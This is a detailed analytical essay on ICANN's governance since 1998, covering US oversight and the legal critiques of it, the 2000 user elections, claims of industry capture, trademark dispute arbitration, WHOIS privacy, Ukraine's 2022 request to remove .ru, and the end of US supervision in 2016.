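Officials asked ICANN for changes. They thought its draft bylaws gave ordinary users too little say, and they questioned it about membership, transparency and conflicts of interest. ICANN revised the bylaws and promised to publish the minutes of its board meetings promptly. Froomkin says it often broke that promise and later scaled back its concessions on board elections.

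The first nine directors were chosen because they knew little about the dispute. Postel told Congress that IANA had invited suggestions from everyone, but the interests could not agree on representatives. IANA then turned to people of good reputation who had stayed out of the dispute, he said. Esther Dyson, a technology publisher and investor, became chair. Accounts differ on who chose the directors. GAO, relying on ICANN and the department, reported that Postel selected them and that officials took no part. Froomkin writes that Sims and European Union officials recruited most of them, and that Magaziner helped recruit Dyson.

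Neutral directors made sense as long as Postel, the intended chief technical officer, supplied the knowledge and the trust. When he died on October 16, ICANN lost the person whose standing best justified its authority. Nine days later the nominees met, some by telephone, and decided to make themselves the board.

Sims offered a different answer in a 1999 reply to one of Froomkin's early complaints, later reposted by the network engineer Barry Shein. Sims wrote that ICANN's job was to keep the DNS stable, "to not screw it up". He argued that giving users direct power would put stability at risk, and that if the private approach failed, the realistic alternative was control by a body of governments. He also asked, reasonably, when "the public" had ever been in charge of the internet. His argument is persuasive for the daily running of the root, where a vote adds nothing, but much less so for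 rules about who may keep a name.

### What the government gave, and what it kept

The department and ICANN signed a memorandum of understanding on November 25, 1998. It nominally set up a joint research project to "design, develop, and test" methods for moving DNS management into private hands. Froomkin writes that, in practice, ICANN would study privatization by acting as though it had already happened. In February 1999, the department formally designated ICANN as the corporation the White Paper had called for.

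The department kept the most important powers. The memorandum ran only to September 2000, and the department could end it on 120 days' notice. In October 1998 the department had also amended its agreement with NSI, which promised not to change the root without the department's written authorization. This clause in a supplier's contract settled, in the government's favor, the dispute that Postel's email had started.

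### Froomkin's dilemma and the replies

Froomkin's case against all this starts from the claim that ICANN makes policy and does not merely set technical standards. His main example is the trademark arbitration that ICANN soon required every holder of a .com, .net or .org name to accept, which changed the terms of more than 20 million registrations. He then asks whether the Commerce Department controls that policy.

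Froomkin concludes that the Department of Commerce's arrangement with ICANN is illegal whether or not the department is making rules through ICANN. If it is, the Administrative Procedure Act requires the department to publish its proposals, take comments, respond to them and be ready to defend the result in court, and it had done none of this for ICANN's rules. If it is not, the department has handed public power to a private group. The Supreme Court held such a delegation unconstitutional in *Carter v. Carter Coal* in 1936, because private parties can use such power arbitrarily or for themselves.

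He thinks the lack of a statute makes this worse. When Congress lets a private body write rules, it normally does so explicitly, and an agency reviews them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, takes public comment before it accepts a stock exchange's rules. The Commerce Department had no comparable procedure for ICANN, but it influenced ICANN informally. When the department objected in 1999 to a $1 fee per domain name, ICANN dropped the fee within two weeks.

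Froomkin accepts that some of what the department did was lawful. A federal statute forbids agencies to set up corporations without permission from Congress, and in his view the department complied by describing the corporation it wanted and waiting for others to create it.

GAO had already taken the department's side on most points. It found that the White Paper was a genuine policy statement, that the department had not created ICANN, and that existing statutes allowed the agreements between them. Froomkin answers that GAO looked at the wording of the agreements but not at how the department directed ICANN afterward.

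Sims, who had helped create ICANN, replied with Cynthia Bauerly in Lewis & Clark Law School's law review (2002). They argued that ICANN is not a federal agency, that the department makes no rules through it, and that ICANN exercises no governmental power, so there was nothing to delegate. Froomkin answered in *Form and Substance in Cyberspace* (2002) that the government was still asserting control over the DNS, and he proposed limiting ICANN to technical coordination.

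Only one point reached an appeals court, and ICANN won it. In *McNeil v. VeriSign, Inc* (2005), the Ninth Circuit held that ICANN "is not a government actor", which defeated free-speech and due-process claims against it. But those claims were not against the Commerce Department. The ruling also does not resolve the dilemma, because if ICANN is private, the objection to handing public power to private parties applies instead.

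The argument depends on whether control of the root is public power at all. ICANN said it was not, because root server operators were free to copy their file from somewhere else. Froomkin partly concedes this, since control of the root consists mainly of publishing data that others choose to rely on. But in January 1998 some operators did choose another source, and a presidential adviser had the choice reversed within a week, which counts heavily against ICANN's version. Froomkin's position is less secure legally. He acknowledges that the Supreme Court had apparently not considered a delegation to a private group since the New Deal, and the older cases concerned statutes, while there was no statute here.

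ICANN explained its authority differently depending on the challenge. To people who called it a regulator, it said that it had no regulatory authority "of any kind" and only the power of the consensus it represented. To explain why registrars had to obey it, ICANN pointed to the government's "inherent control" over the registries. The first answer appeals to participation, but ICANN could not show that the consensus existed. The second appeals to lawful authority that was not ICANN's own.

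Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, reached a similar diagnosis using institutional economics. In *Ruling the Root* (2002), he argued that exclusive control of the root had become a way to regulate matters well beyond engineering, above all trademarks. Froomkin's remedy was to bring public power back under public law, but Mueller has long favored governance independent of states. *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025) continues his account to the end of US control.

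In 2000, GAO found it "unclear" whether the law allowed the Commerce Department to transfer the root to ICANN, in part because nobody had established whether the root was government property. The department replied that it had not looked into the question because it had no plans to transfer the root.

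## Did giving stakeholders seats prevent capture?

NTIA had asked for a corporation that no self-interested faction could take over. ICANN's founders divided its board among the groups with a stake in domain names, expecting registries, trademark owners, engineers and ordinary users to keep one another in check. Users were the hardest group to seat because there were hundreds of millions of them and they had never chosen representatives together.

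### Who holds the votes

Sixteen directors vote on ICANN's board today. Three supporting organizations, which draft policy, choose two directors each. ICANN's community of individual users, known as At-Large, chooses one, and a nominating committee chooses eight. The chief executive, whom the board appoints, holds the remaining seat.

| Group | Directors it chooses | What it can block |
|---|---|---|
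| Generic names organization (.com, .org and others) | 2 | New policy for generic domains |
| Country-code names organization (.uk, .br and others) | 2 | New global policy for country domains |
| Address organization | 2 | New global policy for network addresses |
| At-Large | 1 | Nothing on its own |
| Nominating committee | 8 | Nothing once it has made its choices |
| Governmental Advisory Committee | None | The board needs a 60% vote to reject its consensus advice |

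Since 2016, the board has needed a 60% vote, rather than a simple majority, to reject advice from the governments' committee. The higher threshold applies only to advice the committee adopts by consensus, so a single government's formal objection can keep it from applying.

Most of the arguments over money take place in the generic names organization, whose council votes in two houses. One house seats registries and registrars, the companies that have contracts with ICANN. The other has six votes for commercial interests such as trademark lawyers and internet providers, six for non-commercial interests, and one for an independent member. A new policy needs at least a majority in each house, so registries and registrars can block any new policy that would bind them if they vote together. Commercial and non-commercial users could also block a policy together, but they seldom want the same things,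 and neither group has enough votes to be sure of blocking one alone.

ICANN has no legal power to command anyone, so it needed the registries' consent to regulate them. The registries agreed in their contracts to follow only policies that had consensus behind them, and a veto over their own regulation was one of the conditions of that agreement.

The nominating committee works against industry control because it fills half the board. For most of ICANN's history, At-Large has named five of the committee's fifteen voting members, while registries and registrars have named one each.

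ICANN's money comes from a much narrower group than the stakeholders who hold seats. Registries and registrars supply well over 90% of its ordinary revenue, mostly through fees that total a little under 50 cents a year for each generic domain name. Verisign is the largest payer. ICANN's income therefore rises when the industry sells more names, so the two share a financial interest however the seats are allocated. ICANN's president proposed in 2002 that governments pay a share too, but they never became significant funders.

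### The election of 2000

The original plan gave users a larger role. Individual users would choose nine of the nineteen directors, the supporting organizations would choose another nine, and the president would hold the last seat. The founders did not specify how users would choose. In late 1999 the board favored having users elect a council, which would then pick the directors. After nonprofit groups objected at a meeting in Cairo in March 2000, the board agreed to let users fill five of the nine seats by direct online election, one in each region of the world.

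Anyone with an email address and a postal address could join for free. Applicants registered on ICANN's website, then activated their membership with a code sent by post. ICANN expected 20,000 registrations at most. The Carter Center, which usually observes national elections, wrote in its *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections for Five Seats* that about 158,000 people registered, 76,183 activated their membership, and 34,035 voted during ten days in October. *The End of the Experiment* (Palfrey, 2004), a critical study of ICANN's attempts at openness, lists the winners and their votes.

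| Region | Members | Votes cast | Winner | Winner's votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia/Pacific | 38,397 | 17,745 | Masanobu Katoh, Japan | 13,913 |
| Europe | 23,519 | 11,309 | Andy Müller-Maguhn, Germany | 5,948 |
| North America | 10,694 | 3,449 | Karl Auerbach, United States | 1,074 |
| Latin America/Caribbean | 3,571 | 1,402 | Ivan Moura Campos, Brazil | 946 |
| Africa | 321 | 130 | Nii Quaynor, Ghana | 67 |

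Voters ranked the candidates. Auerbach's 1,074 votes were well short of a majority, and he won in the fifth round, after the software transferred votes from weaker candidates.

Both registration and voting had problems. A surge of applicants, mainly from Asia, overwhelmed ICANN's server in the last days of registration. ICANN refused to extend the deadline by a week or two, and nobody knows how many people gave up. The letters were addressed only in the Latin alphabet, and many never arrived, especially in China. On the first day of voting, a fault kept voters out for half the day. Later, 2,800 people got an error message when they tried to vote, though all but 115 came back and voted.

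The allegations about Asia were more serious than the technical faults. Some people there had apparently registered others in batches and may have voted on their behalf. A Japanese nonprofit group reported that a Japanese company and several government agencies had solicited registrations and votes for a Japanese candidate. The Carter Center had not observed this itself and did not estimate its extent. Its observer concluded that nobody could vouch for the list of voters, but that the election was valid as a first experiment. He had served on the seven-member committee that designed the election, and he followed the campaign only through ICANN's website.

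The small regional electorates were a deeper problem because they made a seat easy to win. Sixty-seven people chose Africa's director, so anyone who recruited seventy people with postal addresses there could have elected someone else. Nine days after the polls closed, Greg Crew, the director who had chaired the election committee, warned in an email that the large gap between possible and actual voters could lead to capture by special interests. *ICANN At Large Membership At a Crossroads*, a review of the debate, quotes the message. Crew's remedy was a council between the voters and the board, an idea the board had dropped in Cairo.

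In *The feasibility of global democracy*, Klein (2001) saw the same election as evidence against the claim that global democracy could not work. He thought the election had worked well enough to justify spending money on improving it. Ten research teams reached a similar conclusion in the NGO and Academic ICANN Study's *ICANN, Legitimacy, and the Public Voice* (2001). They found that people in every region had complaints but widely regarded the result as legitimate, and they proposed letting users elect the same number of directors as the supporting organizations did.

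Klein is right about the mechanics of the election, since a bigger server and better mailings would have fixed most of the problems. Crew's objection is harder to answer. Fewer than one in ten thousand of the world's internet users voted, and a well-organized company or government could have outnumbered them in most regions. Still, the alternative was to have a committee choose the directors, and a committee is also open to influence, with members who are easier to find than voters.

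### Why ICANN stopped holding elections

In February 2002, ICANN published a case for reform by its president, M. Stuart Lynn (ICANN, 2002). He wrote that ICANN had too little money and too much process, and that essential participants were staying away. Most root server operators and most country registries had signed no agreement with it. Many of the organizations it needed saw it as "more of a debating society" than a working body. He argued that its mission did not include inventing "new institutions of global democracy".

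Lynn wanted governments to represent the public by nominating five of the fifteen board members. A nominating committee would propose five more, and the rest would hold their seats by virtue of their office. A committee of the board rejected the government seats that May, according to Mondaq's *ICANN Committee Refines Governance Reform Proposal*. The final design had no government or elected directors. The five elected directors' terms ended in December 2002, and users received an advisory committee, which had no vote on the board until 2010.

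Lynn was right that an election in Ghana or Germany did nothing to get root server operators to participate. But he did not show that the elected directors were keeping anyone away. He also did not base his case on the irregularities in the 2000 election, which a second election might have fixed.

His critics suspected another motive. Froomkin said in Internet News' *Some Say ICANN Loses Legitimacy* that the staff was making sure it "never has to face the user community in an election again". Auerbach had given the staff some reason to want to avoid elections. He began asking to see ICANN's financial records in December 2000, sued for them in March 2002 and won in July. He could not win a vote on a board of nineteen, but as a director he had a legal right to inspect the books, which no advisory committee has.

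Without elections, ICANN had to rely on its claim to speak for a consensus. Weinberg (2000), in *ICANN and the Problem of Legitimacy*, had already called that claim illusory. ICANN had no procedure for recognizing a consensus or its absence, and he doubted that consensus was possible on the issues it handled. Weinberg thought ICANN worked much like a government agency, but without courts in place to review its decisions. An elected board could have partly answered him by pointing to the voters, but ICANN's appointed board had to argue that its members had listened well.

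### What happened to public comments

Palfrey and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Center tried to measure how well ICANN had listened. They collected about 100,000 messages posted to its forums and mailing lists between late 1998 and July 2003. They then picked four decisions and sorted the comments on each into for, against and off the point, reading every comment where there were fewer than 400 and a random sample where there were more. Participation was very uneven. Where a few people dominated a discussion, most of what they posted was abusive or irrelevant.

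The four decisions turned out as follows:

- **New domains in 2000.** The board accepted some bids that commenters liked, such as .coop, and one for .biz that most of them disliked. It turned down others that had more supporters than critics.
- **Verisign's waiting list.** Verisign wanted to sell places in line for names that might expire. Commenters were overwhelmingly opposed, and so was the council for generic names. The board approved it.
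- **The transfer of .org.** Few people commented. The board chose the Internet Society, and a consultant's technical review probably counted for more than the comments did.
- **The reform of 2002.** Commenters were almost unanimously against it, particularly the end of elections. The board went ahead.

Palfrey concluded that users had no reason to expect their comments in ICANN's forums to change anything. Recommendations from staff, outside reviewers and the supporting organizations predicted the board's decisions better than users' comments did. Andrew McLaughlin, ICANN's former chief policy officer, published a rebuttal. Palfrey conceded that the forums were among the least important ways to take part.

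Another problem with treating these numbers as evidence of capture is that commenters are self-selected, as the 226 signatories of the 1997 plan were. Any energetic group could easily steer a board that obeyed commenters. The study is good evidence that ICANN was not accountable to the people who wrote in, but it does not establish that ICANN was serving the industry instead, except perhaps in the case of Verisign's waiting list.

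### A market in new endings

New top-level domains are a better test of industry influence. They give registries more to run and registrars more to sell, while trademark owners face the cost of defending their brands in each one. ICANN also has a financial interest, because it charges for applications and then collects yearly fees.

In 2000, ICANN charged each of 47 applicants about $50,000 and chose seven new domain endings. A few more followed during the next decade. On June 20, 2011, the board voted to accept applications for almost any ending. The fee was $185,000 per application, and the round that opened in January 2012 drew 1,930 applications. The fees came to about $357 million before refunds, although ICANN's stated aim was only to recover its costs.

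Peter Dengate Thrush, the chairman who had pushed for the program, left the board when his term ended, days after the vote. Within weeks he was executive chairman of Top Level Domain Holdings, a company formed to acquire and run new domains. He had supported the program for years, so the timing does not prove that the prospect of a job influenced him, but no ICANN rule barred him from taking one.

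In December 2011, ICANN barred directors who vote to approve a domain application from working for any company involved in that domain for the next twelve months. The rule would not have stopped Dengate Thrush, because he had voted for the program as a whole and not for any particular application. It also covers only directors, not the staff who negotiate the contracts.

The program is not a clear case of capture, because what the industry wanted also fit ICANN's stated purpose. The White Paper had called for competition, and adding rivals to .com was the obvious way to get it. The results have been respectable. CircleID's *From Apps to Agents*, by an employee of a domain company, puts registrations under the new endings at 52.9 million, about 13% of all domain names.

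ICANN did not open another round until April 2026, with a base fee of $227,000. By the August deadline it had 1,615 applications from 481 applicants. Thirteen applicants, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, wanted .agent, the most contested ending. According to CircleID's *After the Close*, Link Freedom Group, a company based in Malta, announced that it had applied for more than 300 names, which would be close to a fifth of the total.

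ICANN has changed its rules for settling rival claims in ways that disadvantage such companies. In 2012, applicants who wanted the same name could make a private deal in which the winner paid the others to withdraw, so a company could profit from applications it never meant to win. ICANN now bans these settlements. If competitors remain, it holds an auction and keeps the proceeds, according to the trade news site Domain Incite. A body under the industry's control would be very unlikely to have made this change. But ICANN now gets the money that losing applicants used to share, so the change doesn't prove that it was acting in the public interest.

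By November 17, 2026, applicants had withdrawn a few bids and replaced 152 names with their second choices. That left 1,610 applications, 44% of them competing with another, according to CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation*. Evaluation has only begun, and governments, trademark owners and others can still object into March 2027.

The regional figures are the most discouraging result so far. North America and Europe account for 85% of the applications, and Africa and Latin America together account for less than 2%. ICANN's *Application Statistics* (2026) lists only seven applicants from Africa and nine from Latin America and the Caribbean, even though ICANN had offered to cover up to 80% of the fee for applicants who needed help. Perhaps 75 organizations worldwide qualified for that discount. Equal seats for every region, which ICANN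 tried in 2000, would not have changed who could afford to run a registry.

### Captured or balanced?

Leibovitch (2025), writing on ICANN's mailing list for individual users, called the organization's model "a smokescreen to enable an industry to regulate itself". Several facts support this view. The industry provides nearly all of ICANN's money and can veto policies that would bind it. Verisign has kept .com without competition. The directors elected by users, who were the least dependent on the industry, lasted two years. Leibovitch does think the committees that look after the technical infrastructure work well, but he credits their expertise, not their mix of stakeholders.

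Defenders of the structure can reply that there is no single industry that could capture ICANN. Registrars buy names from registries, so they want lower wholesale prices than registries do. Trademark owners pay ICANN nothing directly, yet they obtained mandatory arbitration over names almost immediately. If registries and registrars had been in charge, they would not have waited until 2012 for the large expansion in top-level domains that many of them had wanted since the 1990s. Trademark owners and governments delayed that program for years and won protections before it opened.

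Both sides have good examples because they describe different kinds of decision. The seats and vetoes apply to policy, the general rules that pass through the supporting organizations. No faction has dominated there, and the usual complaint is that nothing gets done. But ICANN settles domain prices and the length of a registry's tenure in contracts that it negotiates with one company at a time. Other groups may comment on a contract, but they have no vote outside the board.

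Nearly all the decisions that look most like capture took this second route. Verisign got its renewal right for .com in the 2006 settlement, and its waiting list was a new service under its contract. In 2019 ICANN removed the limits on what the .org registry could charge, although nearly all of the more than 3,000 public comments opposed the change. In each case, ICANN agreed to something a registry wanted that was hard to reconcile with competition or low prices.

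These cases meet the test for capture better than anything in the policy process does, but there are only a handful of them, and critics remember them because the registry won. ICANN could also argue that it had little leverage over Verisign in 2006. The ban on private settlements counts against a broader charge of capture, since ICANN imposed it on the companies that fund it.

Vetoes also protect whatever is already in place. Even if registrars, trademark owners and users all agreed that Verisign should have to compete for .com, their votes would not reopen its contract.

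## Did a technical coordinator stay technical?

A list of names needs few rules. Each name must have one holder, and the records must be correct. But holders depend on their entries, and a business that loses its domain name loses its website and email everywhere. Anyone who can take a name away can attach conditions to keeping it, including conditions unrelated to finding computers.

### Why a list attracts other jobs

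Suppose a French company wants to stop someone abroad from selling fake handbags under its brand. It could sue where the seller lives, if it can identify the seller, or it could ask whoever keeps the entry for the seller's domain name to delete it. Deletion is easy and takes effect worldwide within a couple of days. The site stays on its server and can reappear under another name, but it loses most of its customers.

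Governments see the same opportunity. A 1999 US statute lets a trademark owner sue the domain name itself where its registry is located, which for .com is Virginia, even if the dispute has little to do with the United States. Struve and Wagner (2001), in *Realspace Sovereigns in Cyberspace*, warned that basing jurisdiction on where a registry happens to be would give other states a reason to set up their own roots, and that a divided DNS would be worth much less to everyone.

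ICANN seldom touches an individual name. It works through contracts, accrediting registrars on conditions that they must pass on to their customers.

### Trademarks

Trademark owners were the first to use this chain of contracts. Under ICANN's *Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (1999), everyone who registers a .com name accepts arbitration as part of the purchase. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for intellectual property, designed the policy, WIPO says, at the US government's request. A complaint runs as follows:

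1. The trademark owner picks one of five arbitration providers that ICANN has approved. It must show that the name is identical or confusingly similar to its mark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered it and is using it in bad faith.
2. The provider has the registrar lock the name and confirm who holds it.
3. The holder has 20 days to respond.
4. The provider appoints one panelist or three. The complainant chooses the number, but a holder facing one panelist can insist on three.
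5. The panel has 14 days to decide. If the complainant wins, the registrar cancels the name or transfers it.

Panels cannot award damages, and either side can still go to court. The provider chooses a sole panelist without input from either side. For a three-member panel, each side proposes candidates for one seat, but a domain holder who asks for the larger panel has to pay half the fee.

Adjibi, Avgetidis and colleagues counted 116,341 domain name disputes between December 1999 and August 2024 (*Repairing Trust in Domain Name Disputes Practices*, 2026). Panels issued 8,476 decisions in 2025 (Domain Name Wire, *UDRP cybersquatting decisions fall in 2025*, 2026). GigaLaw, a law firm that tracks the cases, reports that decisions in the second quarter of 2026 rose more than 11% from a year earlier.

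Complainants nearly always win. Domain Name Wire's *UDRP decisions up 10% in Q3* (2025) reports that 93.3% of that quarter's decisions ordered a transfer. Adjibi and colleagues used language models to extract data from 90,153 decisions in English and found that the transfer rate depends heavily on the panel and on whether the domain holder responds.

| Complainant's win rate | Holder does not respond | Holder responds |
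|---|---|---|
| One panelist | Over 95% at most providers | Over 70% at all but one provider |
| Three panelists | Over 70% at most providers | Below 50% |

The high overall rate is weak evidence of bias, because the policy targets flagrant cybersquatting and many holders have no defense. Of the 446 holders who faced at least ten complaints, 279 lost every time. The table also does not prove that larger panels are fairer, since people ask for three panelists when they expect a close case.

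A better criticism is that complainants choose the provider. Providers earn fees only when they are chosen, so they have a reason to be known for ruling in complainants' favor. To see whether complainants shop for favorable providers, Adjibi and colleagues looked at law firms, which file often enough to learn where they win. Of the 291 firms that kept alternating between providers, 169 were more likely to choose a provider the more they had won there. Another 62 firms moved to a new provider right after a loss. Together these firms filed 26,977 disputes, about 30% of those analyzed.

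That figure is an upper limit because it includes every dispute such a firm filed, including any where the firm returned to a provider because it knew the procedures. Complainants won 97.4% of cases at the Czech Arbitration Court in late 2025, against 94.0% at WIPO, a small difference in win rates but less than half the risk of losing. Yet the Czech court had received under 4% of all disputes by August 2024, so most complainants were not choosing a provider solely for its win rate. The study also found little evidence that panelists favored their law firms' clients.

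Domain name holders still get a poor deal. Panels have found that 596 complainants tried to seize a name in bad faith, but the holder recovers nothing in these cases. Froomkin and Lemley (2001) argued in *ICANN and Antitrust* that registrars in a competitive market might have competed over how well they resolved trademark disputes, and that a single policy prevented this. They may be right, but a trademark owner would then have faced the rules of whichever registrar the cybersquatter preferred. The single policy is also cheaper than going to court. Adjibi and colleagues estimate that a case costs a complainant with a lawyer about $4,600 on average, while legal fees of $100,000 are common in US cybersquatting suits.

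In 2011, ICANN promised to review its domain-name dispute policy, the UDRP. The review still had not started by June 2026, according to lawyer Philip Corwin's CircleID article *UDRP Review Is a Test of the MSM*. Meanwhile, ICANN has kept expanding the policy, drafting rules for complaints by intergovernmental organizations, with arbitration for domain holders who want to challenge the result (ICANN, 2026).

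### The public directory

WHOIS, the public directory of domain name holders, began as a tool for engineers, who needed to know whom to call when another operator's machine was causing trouble. Listing contact details was a custom until ICANN's contracts required registrars to publish each holder's name, postal address, email address and telephone number.

By then most holders were not engineers. Trademark lawyers were using the directory to find cybersquatters, police and security researchers were using it to trace fraud, and spammers were harvesting its addresses. For a fee, registrars would list their own details in place of a customer's.

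European data protection authorities told ICANN in 2003 that publishing everyone's details was hard to reconcile with their law. ICANN's groups argued about it for fifteen years. Trademark owners and police wanted the directory open, while privacy advocates wanted it closed. It stayed open because they couldn't agree on a replacement.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applied from May 25, 2018, ended the stalemate because it carried fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Without new rules, registrars would have had to break either the law or their contracts. On May 17, ICANN's board adopted emergency rules that let registrars hide personal details from the public while still collecting them. ICANN then sued a German registrar, EPAG, which planned to stop collecting some of the contact details. Within days, a court in Bonn refused to order EPAG to keep collecting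 them. The permanent rules took effect only in August 2025. In Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever*, Mueller counts this slow response among ICANN's failures.

A public lookup today usually shows the registrar, the dates and the name's servers, but not the holder. Anyone who wants the rest must ask the registrar, which weighs the request against the holder's privacy. In 2023 ICANN opened a service that forwards such requests to participating registrars but does not decide them. A later European directive favors disclosure, requiring registrars to answer legitimate requests within 72 hours.

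Privacy has hindered trademark enforcement. The number of domain names in trademark decisions fell from 16,909 in 2024 to 13,739 in 2025. GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025* attributes the drop partly to unusually large cases in 2024 and partly to hidden registration records, which make it harder to see that one person holds many names and to challenge them together.

### Ukraine's request

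On February 28, 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domains .ru and .рф and the old Soviet .su, to help cancel the security certificates of sites under them, and to shut down root servers in Moscow and St. Petersburg (Fedorov 2022). He argued that Russian websites were spreading the propaganda that made war crimes possible. In *Revitalising Global Internet Governance*, a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, McCarthy (2022) estimates that granting the request would have blocked about 5 million sites.

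OnlineDomain's *Ukraine asks ICANN for sanctions targeting Russia. ICANN refuses!* (2022) reproduces the letter in which ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused Ukraine's request. He wrote that parts of it were beyond ICANN's ability, because independent organizations run the root servers and other companies issue the certificates. On the domains, he cited ICANN's policy of acting on requests from authorized parties inside the country concerned, and said that letting one country decide about another's domain would destroy trust in the system. He added that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority" and that Russians needed the open internet to get reliable information.

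Marby also wrote that no one actor can shut the internet down. That is true, but ICANN manages the content of the root zone and could have sent Verisign a version without .ru, so refusing the request was a choice.

ICANN's refusal to remove .ru was probably the right choice even by Ukraine's own standard. A 2019 Russian law provided for a national DNS, so Russian providers could have kept .ru working inside Russia. People elsewhere would have lost access to .ru sites, including those of the Russian government's critics, and other states would have had the reason Struve and Wagner described for leaving the common root.

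Many in ICANN's community found its neutrality hard to accept. Prykhodko (2022), a Ukrainian participant, asked on ICANN's mailing list for individual users whether a nuclear attack would "be enough to change your neutral position". In March, Domain Incite reported that 36 technology policy veterans, including current and former ICANN directors, supported a list of sanctioned domain names and network addresses that could be blocked. Such a list would not change the root. Several registrars, including GoDaddy and Namecheap, also voluntarily limited their Russian business.

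### The mission clause

Marby's appeal to ICANN's mission had a basis in the organization's bylaws. In 2016, as US supervision ended, it adopted a clause that ICANN's critics had wanted since before the long dispute over .xxx, a domain for pornography. As it stands in *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), the clause forbids ICANN to impose rules on services that use domain names, or on the content they carry, "outside the express scope" of its mission.

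The ban has two important exceptions. First, an annex places disputes over the registration of names, and access to accurate information about registered names, inside ICANN's mission, so the ban does not cover the trademark policy or the directory. Second, nobody can challenge the contracts in force on October 1, 2016, or their renewals, as exceeding the mission. Many of those contracts already contained rules about content. For example, registries that won domains in the 2012 round had to make registrars forbid their customers to engage in piracy or counterfeiting. The ban therefore stopped ICANN from extending its content rules but left the existing ones in place.

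New contract duties that took effect in April 2024 tested this limit. Earlier contracts required registrars only to investigate abuse reports and respond appropriately. Now a registrar with actionable evidence that someone is using a domain name for "DNS abuse" must act promptly to stop or disrupt it. The term covers malware, networks of hijacked computers, phishing (imitating a trusted site to steal passwords), pharming (secretly redirecting users to a false site), and spam that delivers any of these. In July 2024 ICANN sent the .top registry a formal breach notice, partly over its handling of abuse reports.

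Phishing is awkward for the clause because the fraud is usually on the page, so a registrar has to judge content to know that a bank login is false. ICANN can answer that security is part of its mission and that the duty leaves the registrar to choose the remedy. Both points are fair, but a site selling fake medicine also endangers people, and it falls outside the definition. The definition seems to depend more on political agreement than on engineering, since no government defends phishing but governments disagree about what counts as illegal speech or an illegal sale.

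The clause has had some force, however. Applicants for new domains wanted to make binding promises about what websites under them could contain, and ICANN's board concluded that it could not enforce such promises without changing the bylaws. *Jury still out on ICANN's content policing powers*, a trade report, says that important community groups declined to take a side. In June 2024 the board gave up the idea and excluded promises restricting content from the 2026 application round.

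It is harder to tell whether the abuse duties have reduced fraud. CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn’t, About DNS Abuse* points out that blocklists record names with a bad reputation, a wider category than the abuse that registrars must act on.

### Neutral, or absent?

Mueller treats ICANN's refusal of Ukraine's request to remove .ru as proof that a body outside government can stay neutral under geopolitical pressure. Governments that agree on little else still use the same root, and they would have less reason to if ICANN punished countries. If ICANN had removed .ru, it would have had to explain its answer to every later request from a country at war. But this is one case, and the request came from a government with no power over ICANN. We can't infer from it how ICANN would respond to a US court order or US sanctions, which it is bound to obey.

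McCarthy argues the opposite. He writes that the internet's technical bodies have deliberately kept to mandates drawn up in the 1990s, so none of them is an obvious place to deal with misinformation, cyberattacks or data privacy. Governments then act separately, as when the European Commission proposed its own DNS resolver without consulting these bodies. He recommends creating a new body to coordinate the technical bodies and serve as their point of contact for outsiders.

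Some of these harms can be handled by a body with legal authority over them. Within days of Fedorov's letter, the European Union banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik, and internet providers there blocked their sites, with no change to the root. McCarthy's argument is much stronger for ordinary fraud, where the thief, the registrar and the victim may be in three countries and the police in each have little reason to act. Even a ruling may not help quickly. Adjibi and colleagues found more than 2,700 malicious names that stayed with their holders for up to four months after a panel had ordered their transfer.

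A narrow mandate can be defended if it is narrow for everyone, but ICANN's does more for brand owners than for people who are defrauded. ICANN requires every registrar to honor a procedure through which a company can take over a fraudulent name that contains its brand. If the name contains no brand, someone who loses their savings to the site can report it to the registrar.

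## What happened when the United States gave up its supervision?

ICANN did not have to consult the US government when it refused Ukraine's 2022 request to remove .ru from the root zone. Before October 2016, ICANN could not have removed any domain unless NTIA authorized the change. The US government had promised in 1998 to give up that power but kept it for eighteen years.

### What NTIA could do

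The government supervised ICANN under two sets of agreements, the first of which concerned how ICANN ran itself. A Joint Project Agreement replaced the original 1998 memorandum in 2006, and the Affirmation of Commitments replaced that agreement in 2009. Under the Affirmation, teams drawn from ICANN's community, with NTIA taking part, regularly reviewed ICANN's accountability, its security work, its promotion of competition and its handling of WHOIS. The Affirmation was voluntary, and either side could withdraw at any time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* (2016), a briefing for members of Congress.

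NTIA had more leverage under the second agreement, a contract for ICANN to perform the IANA functions at no cost to the government. NTIA could refuse to authorize a change to the root zone, or give the work to another operator when the contract expired. It put the contract out to bid for the term starting in 2012, canceled the first round because no bid met its requirements, and then chose ICANN again.

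NTIA never refused a change. The Congressional Research Service says it had the authority to refuse one, while NTIA's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal Assessment Report* (2016) again describes the job as clerical. The two accounts are compatible if NTIA could refuse only when ICANN had broken its own procedures. The contract was more valuable because it allowed someone outside ICANN to step in if ICANN went bankrupt, stopped doing its job or fell under one group's control.

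The department also had informal influence, as when ICANN dropped its $1 fee in 1999. In August 2005, after thousands of Americans wrote to object to the .xxx domain, the department asked ICANN for more time, and the board postponed its decision. This looked to foreign governments like more than clerical work.

### Pressure from abroad

Those governments raised their objection at the World Summit on the Information Society, a United Nations conference that met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*, Milton Mueller recalled their complaint that the United States had created a governing body and kept all the power over it. The summit adopted a broad definition of internet governance as a job for governments, companies and civil society together, and created the Internet Governance Forum,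 an annual meeting that makes no binding decisions. It didn't settle the dispute, and the United States kept its contract.

American supervision became harder to defend because US diplomats were arguing against government control of the internet everywhere else. They defended the multistakeholder model, in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments make rules together and no group decides alone. Yet every change to the root needed the approval of the United States government. Mueller told Hendrix that other governments attacked this contradiction so effectively at a conference of the International Telecommunication Union in December 2012 that the administration decided to give up its supervision.

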